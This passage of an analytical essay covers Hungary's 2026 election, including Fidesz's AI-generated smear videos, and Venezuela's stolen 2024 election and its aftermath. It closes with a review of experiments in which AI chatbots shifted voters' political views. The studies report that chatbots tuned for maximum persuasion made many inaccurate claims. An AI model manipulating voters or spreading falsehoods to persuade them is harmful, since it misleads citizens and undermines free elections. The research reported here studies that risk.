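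Even so, the opposition could compete. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that the playing field was not level but that candidates campaigned freely. Observers rated voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited. The private channel RTL aired both sides' views, and independent news sites had built a large audience online. The Polish opposition relied on much the same conditions in 2023: an honest count and the survival of rival media.

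### How 53 percent of the vote became 71 percent of the seats

Turnout reached 79.56 percent, a record.

| Party | List vote | Constituencies won | List seats | Total (of 199) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Some accounts give Tisza 55.8 percent, a figure that leaves out postal votes. Most postal voters are ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, and about 84 percent of them chose Fidesz.

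Voters who live in Hungary choose a local candidate and a party list. In each of the 106 constituencies, the candidate with the most votes wins. Tisza led Fidesz by more than 18 points in the constituency vote, and its support was spread widely enough to win 96 constituencies, including every one in Budapest. Tisza won slightly more seats overall than the 135 Fidesz had won in 2022, with slightly less than the 54 percent of the list vote Fidesz received then.

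The other 93 seats are filled from party lists, where Fidesz had built in a second reward for winning. Mixed systems often add the votes of losing candidates to their party's list total, to compensate parties that win few constituencies. Hungarian law also adds the winner's surplus, the votes a successful candidate did not need to beat the runner-up. Hispán writes that this mechanism has repeatedly enlarged the biggest party's share.

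In 2026 this second reward mattered much less than the constituencies. Tisza would have received about 51 list seats on list votes alone, but it got 45 because Fidesz now had 96 losing candidates whose votes counted towards its list. A rough calculation from the vote totals suggests that the surplus rule gave Tisza about six seats. Without it, the party would probably still have passed the 133 seats needed to amend the constitution.

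Fidesz's rules had also put a divided opposition at a disadvantage. A coalition of two parties needs 10 percent of the vote to enter parliament, and a larger one needs 15. A party can run a national list only if it has candidates in at least 71 constituencies. In 2026 several opposition parties stood aside for Tisza. Only five lists ran, the fewest since 1990, and a system designed to help one dominant party against divided opponents now helped the challenger.

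If all the seats had been divided in proportion to the three parties' list votes, Tisza would have won about 109. It could have governed with that many seats, but it could not have changed a cardinal law or removed a protected official, so the new prime minister would have faced obstacles like those that divided control of offices has created in Poland. How much Tisza can repair therefore depends on a distortion in seat allocation that Orbán introduced.

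Fidesz could have changed the system before the vote but may not have seen the need. Political Capital reports that much of the party believed its own claims of certain victory, while friendly pollsters still showed large leads. Most of those who took Tisza seriously assumed it would still fall short of a two-thirds majority. Orbán conceded on election night.

### Péter Magyar's break with Fidesz

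Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, came from inside the governing elite. He was a lawyer who had held posts at state companies and had been married to Judit Varga, Orbán's justice minister until 2023. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Varga, who had countersigned the pardon, withdrew from public life. Magyar gave up his state posts and publicly accused the government of corruption.

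A video of Magyar went viral, and he launched Tisza as an opposition party the next month, according to Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026). Formally, he took over a tiny existing party. That June, Tisza won 30 percent of the vote in the European Parliament election.

Magyar's break with Orbán mattered because there was still an election to contest. He could appeal to conservatives who would never have voted for the old opposition, and he had no part in its past defeats. Unlike the commanders who refused Bolsonaro and the legislators who voted against Yoon, he held no position that his leader needed, and his departure would not have stopped a coup.

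He also knew how Fidesz campaigned. With the help of leaks, he warned voters about smears before they appeared, including an alleged sex video involving two Tisza politicians. Political Capital thinks the warning may have discouraged some pro-government outlets from making full use of the story. It compares the tactic to psychological inoculation, in which seeing a weakened form of a manipulative message helps people resist the full version. In Global Voices' *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026), Péter Krekó of Political Capital makes a similar argument about Russian interference, crediting journalists and experts who exposed it early. Experiments support inoculation in general, but nobody measured how much it helped Tisza.

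### The videos

Fidesz increased its use of AI video just as it lost its main online advantage, paid advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, its politicians, allies and government agencies spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Google and Meta, 87 percent of the Hungarian total. That autumn both companies stopped accepting political advertising in the EU. Most of the best-known AI videos date from the following months, and many came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a Fidesz proxy. One of NEM's founders was a candidate on the Fidesz list, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a briefing based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz.

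The table shows some of the main examples that Demény and colleagues documented.

| Date | Published by | What it showed | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | NEM | A cartoon about Tisza's alleged domestic plans | 28 million |
| 17 October | NEM | Magyar in a straitjacket, muttering in an isolation room | 7.4 million |
| 28 October | Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign chief | Magyar announcing pension cuts in words he never said | 500,000 |
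| 31 October | NEM | Magyar and a former army chief seizing a young man for military service | 10 million |
| Before Christmas | NEM | A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing harmful gifts to a family | 17 million |
| 4 February 2026 | Viktor Orbán, then NEM | Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, phoning Magyar with orders | 5.5 million on the two pages |
| 18–19 February | Fidesz's Budapest branch, then the national party | A girl waiting for her father, a soldier, whom captors execute | About 1.5 million by 10 March |

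Hungary has 8.1 million registered voters, so the largest view counts must include many repeat plays. The Santa Claus video had 17 million views, and Meta's records show that it reached at least 1.9 million different users, still a large part of the electorate. Much of this reach came from advertising, despite the ban. NEM managed to advertise all its AI videos on Meta, and it spent at least 24 million forints (€62,000) on political ads in the first month of the ban. Meta often removed the ads only after hundreds of thousands of people had seen them.

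Orbán's caption identified the phone call video as AI-made, but most of the material had no label. EDMO still judged most of it easy to recognise as artificial, and Lakmusz did not think scenes like the execution or the phone call needed a fact-check. The pension video was more deceptive because it looked like ordinary footage of Magyar, who announced that he would file a criminal complaint.

The most misleading part of the conscription video was a real clip, edited in a way that did not require AI. In it, the former army chief, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, appeared to say that "we should reintroduce mandatory military service". An editor had cut the beginning of the sentence, in which he said that Hungary's situation did not call for it.

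Two obscure Facebook pages, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", concentrated on one constituency outside Budapest, where the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, was standing. Together they ran 473 advertisements, many with AI-made war scenes. Four of the videos each received between 182,000 and 210,000 plays in a district with about 76,000 voters.

Fidesz's side also used AI for text and fake identities. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes how pro-government media circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that promised taxes on pets. Journalists at the news site Telex found around 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles, some with AI-generated pictures, that promoted Fidesz politicians' posts. On the opposition side, a news outlet linked to the small Democratic Coalition published six realistic AI videos that mocked Hungarians abroad for voting for Orbán. None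 of the videos had more than 330,000 views when Demény and colleagues checked in March.

### Did the videos change votes?

Political Capital commissioned a telephone survey of 1,000 adults, conducted on 23–26 March 2026. Seventy-three percent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had made or altered. Of these, 52 percent had sometimes been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent had believed one and later learned it was fake. Among all respondents, 90 percent called using such videos in politics entirely unacceptable.

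The survey asked about videos that respondents believed to be AI-made, so it could not detect people who were fooled and never found out. Some 88 percent of Tisza supporters reported seeing such videos, compared with 53 percent of Fidesz supporters. The gap may mean that Fidesz supporters saw fewer AI-made videos, or that they recognised fewer of those they saw. They also tended to be less confident that they could spot a fake.

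Krekó and colleagues treat public disapproval as a key reason the campaign only partly succeeded, but the data don't establish this. People can object to a video and still come away more afraid of war, a possibility *Synthetic Influence* itself raises in its review of earlier psychological research.

The strongest sign of failure is that Fidesz did not persuade most Hungarians that the danger of war was growing, although its central message was that a vote for Tisza would bring the country into the war in Ukraine. Policy Solutions, another Budapest institute, found that 46 percent of Hungarians perceived an immediate threat of war in 2025 but only 29 percent did in 2026. In Political Capital's polling, 62 percent rejected the idea that Ukraine and the West wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, though 78 percent of government supporters accepted it. The videos may still have had an effect,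 because fear of war might have fallen even further without them.

Magyar also attracted more attention online. His side's 50 most popular Facebook posts between mid-January and mid-March drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. In the last week of the campaign, Magyar received about 50 percent more interactions than Orbán, with 61 posts to Orbán's 81. Supporters' enthusiasm explains much of such a gap, but interactions are an imperfect measure of support. They can include hostile comments and likes from fake accounts, and they may miss frightened voters who watch a video without clicking anything.

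None of this evidence includes a control group of comparable voters who did not see the videos. Researchers can isolate a message's effect by randomly assigning people to see it or not, but nobody did this in Hungary. As a partial substitute, they could compare the change in the vote in Tuzson's constituency, where advertising was heavy, with the change in similar districts nearby. That comparison would still be difficult because a minister's seat attracts unusual attention from both sides.

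The election result had other causes. The economy had stagnated after exceptionally high inflation, public services had deteriorated, and the pardon scandal had damaged a party that claimed to defend children and families. Investigative journalists kept publishing evidence of corruption, and leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials undermined Orbán's claim to protect national sovereignty. Tisza organised local volunteer groups, and Magyar toured the country for two years.

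The timing also suggests that Fidesz was already in trouble. In June 2025, months before most of the videos appeared, a Medián poll had Magyar ahead of Orbán by 53 percent to 44 on competence to be prime minister. More people expected a Tisza victory than a Fidesz one. The videos therefore had to reverse an unfavourable trend. They did not, but they may still have saved Fidesz some votes. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) suggests, based on Fidesz's 36 percent support, that the campaign had a significant impact. But a party that won 54 percent four years earlier would have kept many loyal voters anyway, so neither its remaining support nor its defeat is good evidence of whether the campaign worked.

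Hungary's election shows that an incumbent can have captured media, public money and large amounts of AI video and still lose badly. The result is weaker evidence about AI that persuades people in one-on-one conversation, or about fakes that viewers cannot recognise. The advertising ban also limited the government's campaign, though imperfectly, and an incumbent who controlled the platforms as well as the television channels would not face that limit.

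### Facial recognition and Budapest Pride

Orbán's government had also tried to use AI against protest. In March 2025 parliament banned assemblies that breach a law against showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. Parliament also let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The following month it amended the constitution to put children's protection above every other right except the right to life.

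Police banned Budapest Pride, but the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event and it went ahead on 28 June. Crowd estimates ranged from about 100,000 to 200,000, compared with a previous record of about 35,000. Many people came to defend the right to assemble or to defy Orbán. In July the police said they would not fine participants, but prosecutors later charged Karácsony over organising the march.

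The threat of identification did not prevent a mass protest, and the ban probably made it larger. But nobody knows how many people stayed home for fear of the cameras, and those with the most to lose, such as teachers and other public employees, may have been the most likely to stay away. Facial recognition can give police a list of names, but the state still has to decide to punish the people on it. Fining 100,000 people less than a year before an election would have badly hurt Fidesz politically. A small march in a provincial town would not have had the same protection, and neither would a large one under a government that did not fear voters. The constitutional challenge to the ban was still pending when Hungarians voted in April 2026, according to ODIHR.

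### Repair with a constitutional majority

Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026. The state of danger ended five days later, and parliament soon stopped Hungary's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court. On 15 June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office. By mid-September the government had closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created in 2023 to put pressure on civic groups and journalists. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) reports that the government had also set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. Recovering the assets may be slow, because Fidesz made much of the corruption legal.

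Parliament also passed a law to reform public broadcasting. The government's bill proposed new management, a separate national news agency and a supervisory committee with balanced representation. *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* (Szijarto, 2026) describes how state television then suspended its news and displayed an apology for years of lying. Magyar's government could change the law, whereas Tusk's government in Poland had to take over the state broadcaster through company law because the president could veto legislation.

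The most disputed change concerned President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 for a term lasting until 2029. The presidency is mostly ceremonial, but the president signs laws and can send them to the Constitutional Court for review. Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor and an ally of Orbán, headed that court. PBS's *Hungarian Prime Minister Magyar to amend constitution to remove President Sulyok* reports that Magyar called Sulyok "Orbán's puppet" and gave him until 31 May to leave, but Sulyok stayed.

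On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, Spike reported in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The amendment ended the president's mandate the day after it took effect. It also limited members of parliament to 12 years in office and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which forced Polt out, DW reported.

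Sulyok signed the amendment on 19 July, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary's president signs constitutional amendment ending his own mandate* (2026). He accepted that it followed the letter of the law but said it removed office-holders in a way that "openly violates the rule of law". The speaker of parliament, Ágnes Forsthoffer, took over as interim president. Orbán wrote that "tyranny is no longer a threat but reality", according to Insight Hungary's *Sulyok signs law ending his term in office* (2026).

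The charge that Magyar is copying Orbán has substance, even though Orbán has little credibility on this subject. In 2011 Fidesz used its own two-thirds majority to end the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, more than three years early, after he criticised its judicial reforms. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this violated his rights. Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges, which the EU's Court of Justice found discriminatory. Verfassungsblog (2026) summarises Sulyok's complaint that parliament used a constitutional amendment against one person, applied it to a term already under way and bypassed the Constitutional Court. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, was due to consider the case in October.

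Magyar also wants other Orbán-era officials to go. *Péter Magyar Has Been Warned*, an article in The European Conservative, a magazine hostile to the government, lists the heads of the Supreme Court, the prosecution service, the State Audit Office, the Competition Authority and the Media Council among those he has told to resign or face removal.

The government replies that Fidesz chose these people to obstruct its successors, and that leaving them in place would let a defeated party keep part of its power. ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026) notes that Magyar had also promised before the election to dismiss them. Voters therefore knew what they were choosing. When Sulyok's departure became certain, Magyar said that "the final obstacle to our joint decisions taking effect has been removed".

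The electoral mandate distinguishes this case from a hidden power grab, but Orbán also claimed a mandate for his changes. The argument from necessity is weaker in Hungary than in Poland, because a government with two thirds of the seats can answer an adverse court ruling by amending the constitution. Sulyok could have delayed Tisza's programme, but he could hardly have stopped it. There is a better case for removing officials with stronger powers, such as a chief prosecutor who declines to investigate corruption. Removing them would still do little for the rule of law if the same majority alone chose their successors.

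Tisza has accepted some limits that Fidesz never did, including the cap on a prime minister's time in office. But a party with 141 seats can repeal those limits as easily as it passed them. Hispán warns against replacing one majoritarian practice with another and recommends completely overhauling the electoral law in consultation with the opposition. The government has promised public consultation and a referendum on wider constitutional reform. Hungary cannot serve as a test of V-Dem's ten-year claim for years.

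Electoral reform would be the most convincing evidence of restraint because Tisza would lose seats. Szijarto says Magyar is committed to it. Under the present rules, Tisza could win another constitutional majority with little more than half the vote, and so could Fidesz if it recovered.

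## Venezuela's 2024 election that did not remove the president

President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela lost the election of 28 July 2024, and within days the opposition had published records proving it. He lost by a far wider margin than Viktor Orbán, who conceded on the night he lost by almost 15 points. Maduro stayed in power for another 17 months, until American forces seized him, and Maduro's party was still governing in December 2026.

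Maduro had taken over in 2013 when Hugo Chávez died. Chávez had won the presidency in 1998 and founded the movement called Chavismo, which by 2024 controlled the legislature, the courts, the electoral authority and the armed forces. The opposition had boycotted the 2018 presidential election but returned to the ballot under the Barbados Accord of October 2023, in which the government promised minimum conditions for a competitive vote.

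### An unfair election with a good paper trail

The government broke much of that promise. María Corina Machado won the opposition's primary with more than 90 percent of the vote, but the authorities barred her from running. The National Electoral Council (CNE) then failed to register her replacement, blaming a technical fault, and accepted only the opposition's third choice, the retired diplomat Edmundo González Urrutia. The CNE had invited the Carter Center, an American organisation, to observe the election. The Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) also reports that the rules kept most Venezuelans abroad from voting and that broadcasters heavily favoured Maduro. González could still get his message to voters.

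The voting machines were the fairest part of the system. Each one prints a receipt for the voter to check and drop in a ballot box. When voting ends, it prints a tally sheet, or *acta*, with a code specific to that machine, a digital signature and a QR code containing the results. Party agents are entitled to copies. Poll workers open about half of the boxes and count the receipts by hand. The law requires the National Electoral Council (CNE) to publish the results from every machine.

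An autocrat has little obvious reason to keep a voting system whose results can be verified. Corrales and Kronick (2025) explain in *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote* that Chávez installed it when he was popular and needed to defend real victories against false claims of fraud. Maduro kept it because a verifiable win would give him legitimacy, and he could rely on the army's loyalty if he lost.

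### The official result and the tally sheets

Shortly after midnight the CNE's president announced that Maduro had won by 51.2 percent to 44.2, with 80 percent of results received, and that his lead was irreversible. He led by about 704,000 votes, and about 2.3 million were still uncounted, according to the CNE's later figures.

The announced totals look invented. Taking 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 percent of the 10,058,774 votes in the first announcement and rounding to whole votes gives exactly the totals the CNE reported for Maduro, González and all other candidates. The chance of this happening in a real count is roughly one in 100 million. Somebody probably started with the percentages and worked out the votes from them.

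The CNE never published results for each voting machine. It blamed a cyberattack, although it also said that its transmission network was isolated from the internet. It later said that the attack had hit its website. The Carter Center points out that the CNE could still have given the parties the data on a flash drive. The CNE also cancelled three audits, including one that could have shown whether an attack took place. The UN's four-member panel of election experts wrote in its *Interim Report* (2024) that announcing an outcome without any details "has no precedent in contemporary democratic elections".

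The opposition had prepared for this by organising hundreds of thousands of volunteers to collect tally sheets, photograph the QR codes with a dedicated app and take the sheets to local offices for scanning. Some polling stations refused to give opposition agents their copies, but within two days the campaign had put most of the country's sheets online.

Several outsiders then checked the figures. AP decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 sheets, and the political scientist Dorothy Kronick analysed a slightly larger set in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (2024). The Carter Center compared a random sample of 100 sheets with the campaign's spreadsheet and found no discrepancies.

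| Count | Share of results included | González (million votes) | Maduro (million votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNE, 29 July | 80% | 4.45 | 5.15 |
| CNE, 2 August | 97% | 5.33 | 6.41 |
| AP | 79% | 6.89 | 3.13 |
| The Carter Center | 81.7% | 7.16 | 3.24 |
| Kronick | 82.8% | 7.30 | 3.32 |

On the tally sheets the Carter Center used, González won by 67.1 percent to 30.4. The CNE's final figures put Maduro ahead by almost nine points, a difference of about 45 points between the two margins. Even if every registered voter at the polling stations with missing sheets had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2 percent to 47.8. The CNE's national total also gave González 1.8 million fewer votes than the sheets the opposition had already collected.

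The last three rows of the table agree because they use the same sheets, so their agreement confirms the opposition's arithmetic but doesn't show that the sheets are genuine. Doubting the sheets was reasonable. If they are right, González received about half a million more votes than Chávez did in 2012, even though a fifth of the population had emigrated since then. The polls that predicted a landslide had overestimated the opposition in other recent elections.

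Kronick argues that the sheets are genuine because the government's side also had records of the count. Maduro's agents were entitled to the same printouts, and officials sent the forms recording the hand counts back to the CNE. To fake the result, the opposition would have had to rig machines from a vendor the government had chosen, and thousands of government supporters with evidence of the fraud would have had to keep quiet. Nobody produced a credible conflicting sheet. The weak point in the argument is that the opposition did not systematically collect the hand-count forms. Several dozen agents happened to photograph theirs, and all the legible ones matched the sheets.

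The UN experts found every security feature on the small sample of sheets they reviewed. The National Lawyers Guild, a left-wing American lawyers' association, accused the Carter Center of drifting to the right and of hastily demanding detailed results within a day of the vote. But AP and Kronick reached the same totals without relying on the Center, and the government could have answered all of them by publishing its own copies of the sheets.

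### Why proof of defeat changed nothing

Brazil's printed tallies helped discredit a false claim of fraud in 2022 because the electoral court and most politicians accepted the count. In Venezuela, the losing side controlled the bodies that could have acted on the evidence. The CNE's members had taken office in August 2023, after their predecessors left five years early, and almost all of them had links to the government. One of the few members without such links complained before the vote that the council had not met for two months and that its president was making decisions alone.

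Maduro asked the Supreme Court to verify the result. The court examined the CNE's material without opposition agents or independent observers, published no evidence, and confirmed his victory on 22 August. It had also intervened for the ruling party in 2021, when tally sheets showed that an opposition candidate had won the governorship of Barinas, Chávez's home state, and the court declared the winner ineligible.

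The armed forces were the remaining check on the president, and they apparently stayed loyal to him. Two days after the vote, the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, appeared on television with the high command, and one analyst told The Spokesman-Review that Padrino seemed to be "closing the door on negotiations". A week later, WLRN (2024) reported that a specialist on Latin American militaries saw no sign that the Venezuelan forces' loyalty was weakening.

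Money explains part of this loyalty. Maduro gave the armed forces control of ports, oil concessions and mining projects. According to OCCRP's *How Venezuela Bought Military Loyalty*, officers who fled the country told reporters how generals' companies exploited state projects, though restrictions on reporting make individual cases hard to prove. AP's *Venezuelan leader Maduro may seem desperate*, from late 2025, reports that he also let the military traffic drugs, oil and wildlife.

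Illegal profits also give officers a reason to fear a change of government, because a new one could prosecute them. The United States added to this fear by offering $50 million for information leading to Maduro's arrest and designating an alleged cartel of Venezuelan officials as a terrorist organisation. David Smilde, who has studied Venezuela for more than thirty years, asked what motive officers could have to change sides if the premise of the American operation was that they were a drug cartel.

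An officer who did want to defect would have found it dangerous to look for allies. Chávez reorganised the military and security services after a failed coup in 2002, and by 2024 Maduro had three intelligence services, according to The Irish Times (2024). People the government judged disloyal faced prison and torture, and the punishment was usually harsher for those with military ties. In 2019, a barracks revolt in support of Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader whom Washington then recognised as president, failed when the commanders stood by Maduro. Control over the army tightened further after the 2024 election, according to the University of Navarra's *Maduro and the support of the Armed Forces* (2024). Unlike Yoon, who had placed only a few generals, Chávez and Maduro had spent a quarter of a century promoting, paying and watching their officers.

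Nobody can say how much each of these reasons mattered, since officers who are afraid and officers who are getting rich behave the same way. It is also unclear how loyal the military was. Machado claimed that 80 percent of it supported her, a figure based partly on the conduct of the officers who guarded the ballots. The Loop's *Trump’s strategy for Venezuela must include civil-military relations* casts doubt on her claim. Even if she was right about the lower ranks, they did not act against their commanders.

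Venezuelans protested at once. Two monitoring groups counted 915 protests on 29 and 30 July. Security forces and armed civilian groups known as *colectivos* attacked 138 of them, and 21 people died, most of them from gunfire. By 8 August the UN had reported 23 deaths and the detention of more than 2,400 people, including over a hundred minors. The Venezuelan rights group Foro Penal counted fewer arrests, more than 1,500 by 20 August. González fled to Spain in September after learning that he might be arrested, and Machado went into hiding.

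The repression continued long after the street protests ended. JURIST's *Venezuela continues unchecked mass political persecution, UN report finds* (2025) reports that UN investigators found political persecution continuing through 2025. In May 2025 the government took every state governorship except one. Gunson's *Anniversary of Election Fraud Sees Maduro in Firm Control* described the opposition as "divided and in disarray" a year after its landslide.

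### Maduro's capture and the government that stayed

In early January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela, captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York, where he faces narco-terrorism charges. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reported in October that he argues he has immunity as a head of state. Venezuela said 47 of its troops died in the operation, according to an Anadolu Agency report cited by EUAA, the EU's asylum agency.

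Power passed to Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who took the oath on 5 January accompanied by Padrino López and the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello. The military and Maduro's son pledged loyalty to her, according to Arab News' *Military remains loyal after Maduro ouster, Venezuelan exiles say* (2026). González appealed to the armed forces after the capture, but he did not take office. Williams Cancino, a former member of the security services living in exile, said real change would first require a new high command.

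The United States had supported Machado and González but chose to work with Rodríguez. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by June the Trump administration was overseeing Venezuela's oil sales and managing the revenue under a phased plan, while factions of the ruling party fought over power.

On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a "revamped" electoral authority, guarantees for protesters and a review of court cases, but gave no timetable (Montero, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*). She ruled out a vote in the short term and said she was "the right person" to lead the transition (Semana, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela*, 2026). Asked in November whether she would run for president, she answered "I don't know" (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026). In early December she remained acting president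 and had still not set an election date (The Rio Times, *Venezuela’s Acting President Urges Calm*, 2026).

The raid removed a president but left his government in place, so it does not meet even the first half of the definition of recovery. When voters or defecting officers bring down a government, they can replace it and withdraw their support from its successor. Rodríguez owes her position to Chavismo's own line of succession and to the US government's tolerance. The generals and the US government, which has its own interests in Venezuelan oil, therefore give her the strongest reasons to hold or delay an election. Venezuelans who voted for González have little influence over either.

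The American raid removed Maduro, which the vote, the protests and months of American threats had failed to do. Rodríguez might never have promised elections without it, and if she holds a fair one, the raid will have contributed to a recovery. But oppositions elsewhere can hardly count on foreign military intervention, and this one did not put the 2024 election's winner in office.

### A reporting app and two artificial newsreaders

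Both sides used digital tools in 2024, but the state's best-known tool, VenApp, was ordinary software. It launched in 2022, and Venezuelans used it to report power cuts and medical emergencies. After the election, its developers added a category for reporting "fascist" street protests, and Maduro urged his supporters to use it. The reports included names and addresses of demonstrators and of the opposition's election witnesses, who had collected the tally sheets, according to DFRLab's *How the Venezuelan regime weaponized video and messaging apps to persecute dissidents* (2024).

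Apple and Google removed VenApp from their stores on 31 July, about a day after Maduro began promoting the new function. Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2024) noted that the app still worked for people who already had it, but the page for reporting protesters later stopped loading, according to Context's *Venezuela's government turns to tech to curb election protests*. Officials and supporters directed informers to WhatsApp instead. Neither DFRLab nor Amnesty International gives a number of arrests that began with a report in the app, so its effect is unknown. The campaign moved easily to WhatsApp, which suggests that the government could replace the app but still needed neighbours willing to inform and police willing to act on the reports.

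The same was true of Operation Knock Knock, the government's name for its campaign of arrests. Security forces and their supporters posted videos of detainees confessing and begging Maduro's forgiveness, some set to horror-film music. The police anti-drug division alone posted 24 such videos and "wanted" notices on TikTok in under two weeks, and they drew nearly 284,000 views. The videos were frightening because they showed real prisoners. The government also flew surveillance drones over cities, though DFRLab does not describe any AI in them.

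The clearest use of AI was to protect journalists from the government. At least ten had been arrested since mid-June, and eight were still in prison in early September. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, therefore created two AI-generated newsreaders, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"), to present reporting from about a dozen independent Venezuelan outlets. Its director, Carlos Huertas, said the avatars would be the "face" of the news because reporters still at work were at much greater risk, according to Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024). The avatars made only the most visible job safer, because the police could still arrest the people who gathered the news.

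Government-sponsored campaigns had used AI newsreaders first, to spread fake news a year earlier, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024). If that propaganda was meant to win the election for Maduro, it failed, because he lost the vote by a wide margin.

Maduro stayed in power because judges, generals, police and armed civilians kept serving him after he lost. An incumbent with enough support of this kind does not need AI to block a recovery. Venezuela is much weaker evidence about an incumbent who lacks that support, as Yoon did in South Korea, and who might try to replace it with AI.

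## AI persuasion and censorship against free elections and independent media

Maduro stole the 2024 election because he could not win it honestly. An incumbent who could persuade enough voters, or keep them from hearing the opposition's case, could win an honest count without risking fraud. Fidesz filled its 2026 campaign with AI videos and lost anyway, but every viewer of a video gets the same message, while the strongest evidence of AI persuasion comes from conversations, in which a chatbot can answer each voter's own objections.

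### The experiments in *Science* and *Nature*

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of about nine minutes with one of 19 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them to take one side of a political issue from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

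A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group, more than larger models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message with one model and 52 percent more persuasive with another. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice below one percentage point, though opinions on a policy are generally easier to move than votes.

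Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than a point. Supplying facts mattered more. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. The researchers also increased persuasion by training a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind most, and having the chatbot send that one. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

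The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the share for the March version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most effective settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, while getting almost 30 percent of its claims wrong. The errors seem to be a by-product of these settings rather than a source of persuasion, since a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author on both this study and the one in *Nature*, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

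For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the first round of the 2025 presidential election. Each participant talked to a GPT or DeepSeek model that promoted either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, the eventual winner. Afterwards the two groups' preferences differed by 9.9 points on a 100-point scale. The study had no neutral group, so this figure combines the effects of both chatbots. If they were equally persuasive, each moved its average listener by about five points. Participants who initially opposed the promoted candidate moved more, by about ten points in Waldron's account.

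Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the chatbots' persuasive effect in Poland fell by 78 percent when the researchers forbade them to use facts. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot's claims were somewhat less accurate than its rival's, and chatbots promoting the right-leaning candidate also made more errors in the American and Canadian experiments.

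The Canadian effect was about as large as the Polish one, but among 2,306 Americans in 2024 the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups was only 2.9 points. Only the American experiment provides figures on how long the effect lasted. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change remained after more than a month, based on how each person's immediate shift related to their later one. But when they compared the two groups' candidate preferences at follow-up, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

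### Newer models

All the models in these two studies are now out of date. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Models released later that year did better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The chatbots were also more persuasive on the minimum wage, but a technical fault had blanked the human video on that issue, so the comparison relies on an adjusted figure from the earlier study. Telling the models to use facts made some slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, so the method from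 the *Science* study does not work for every model.

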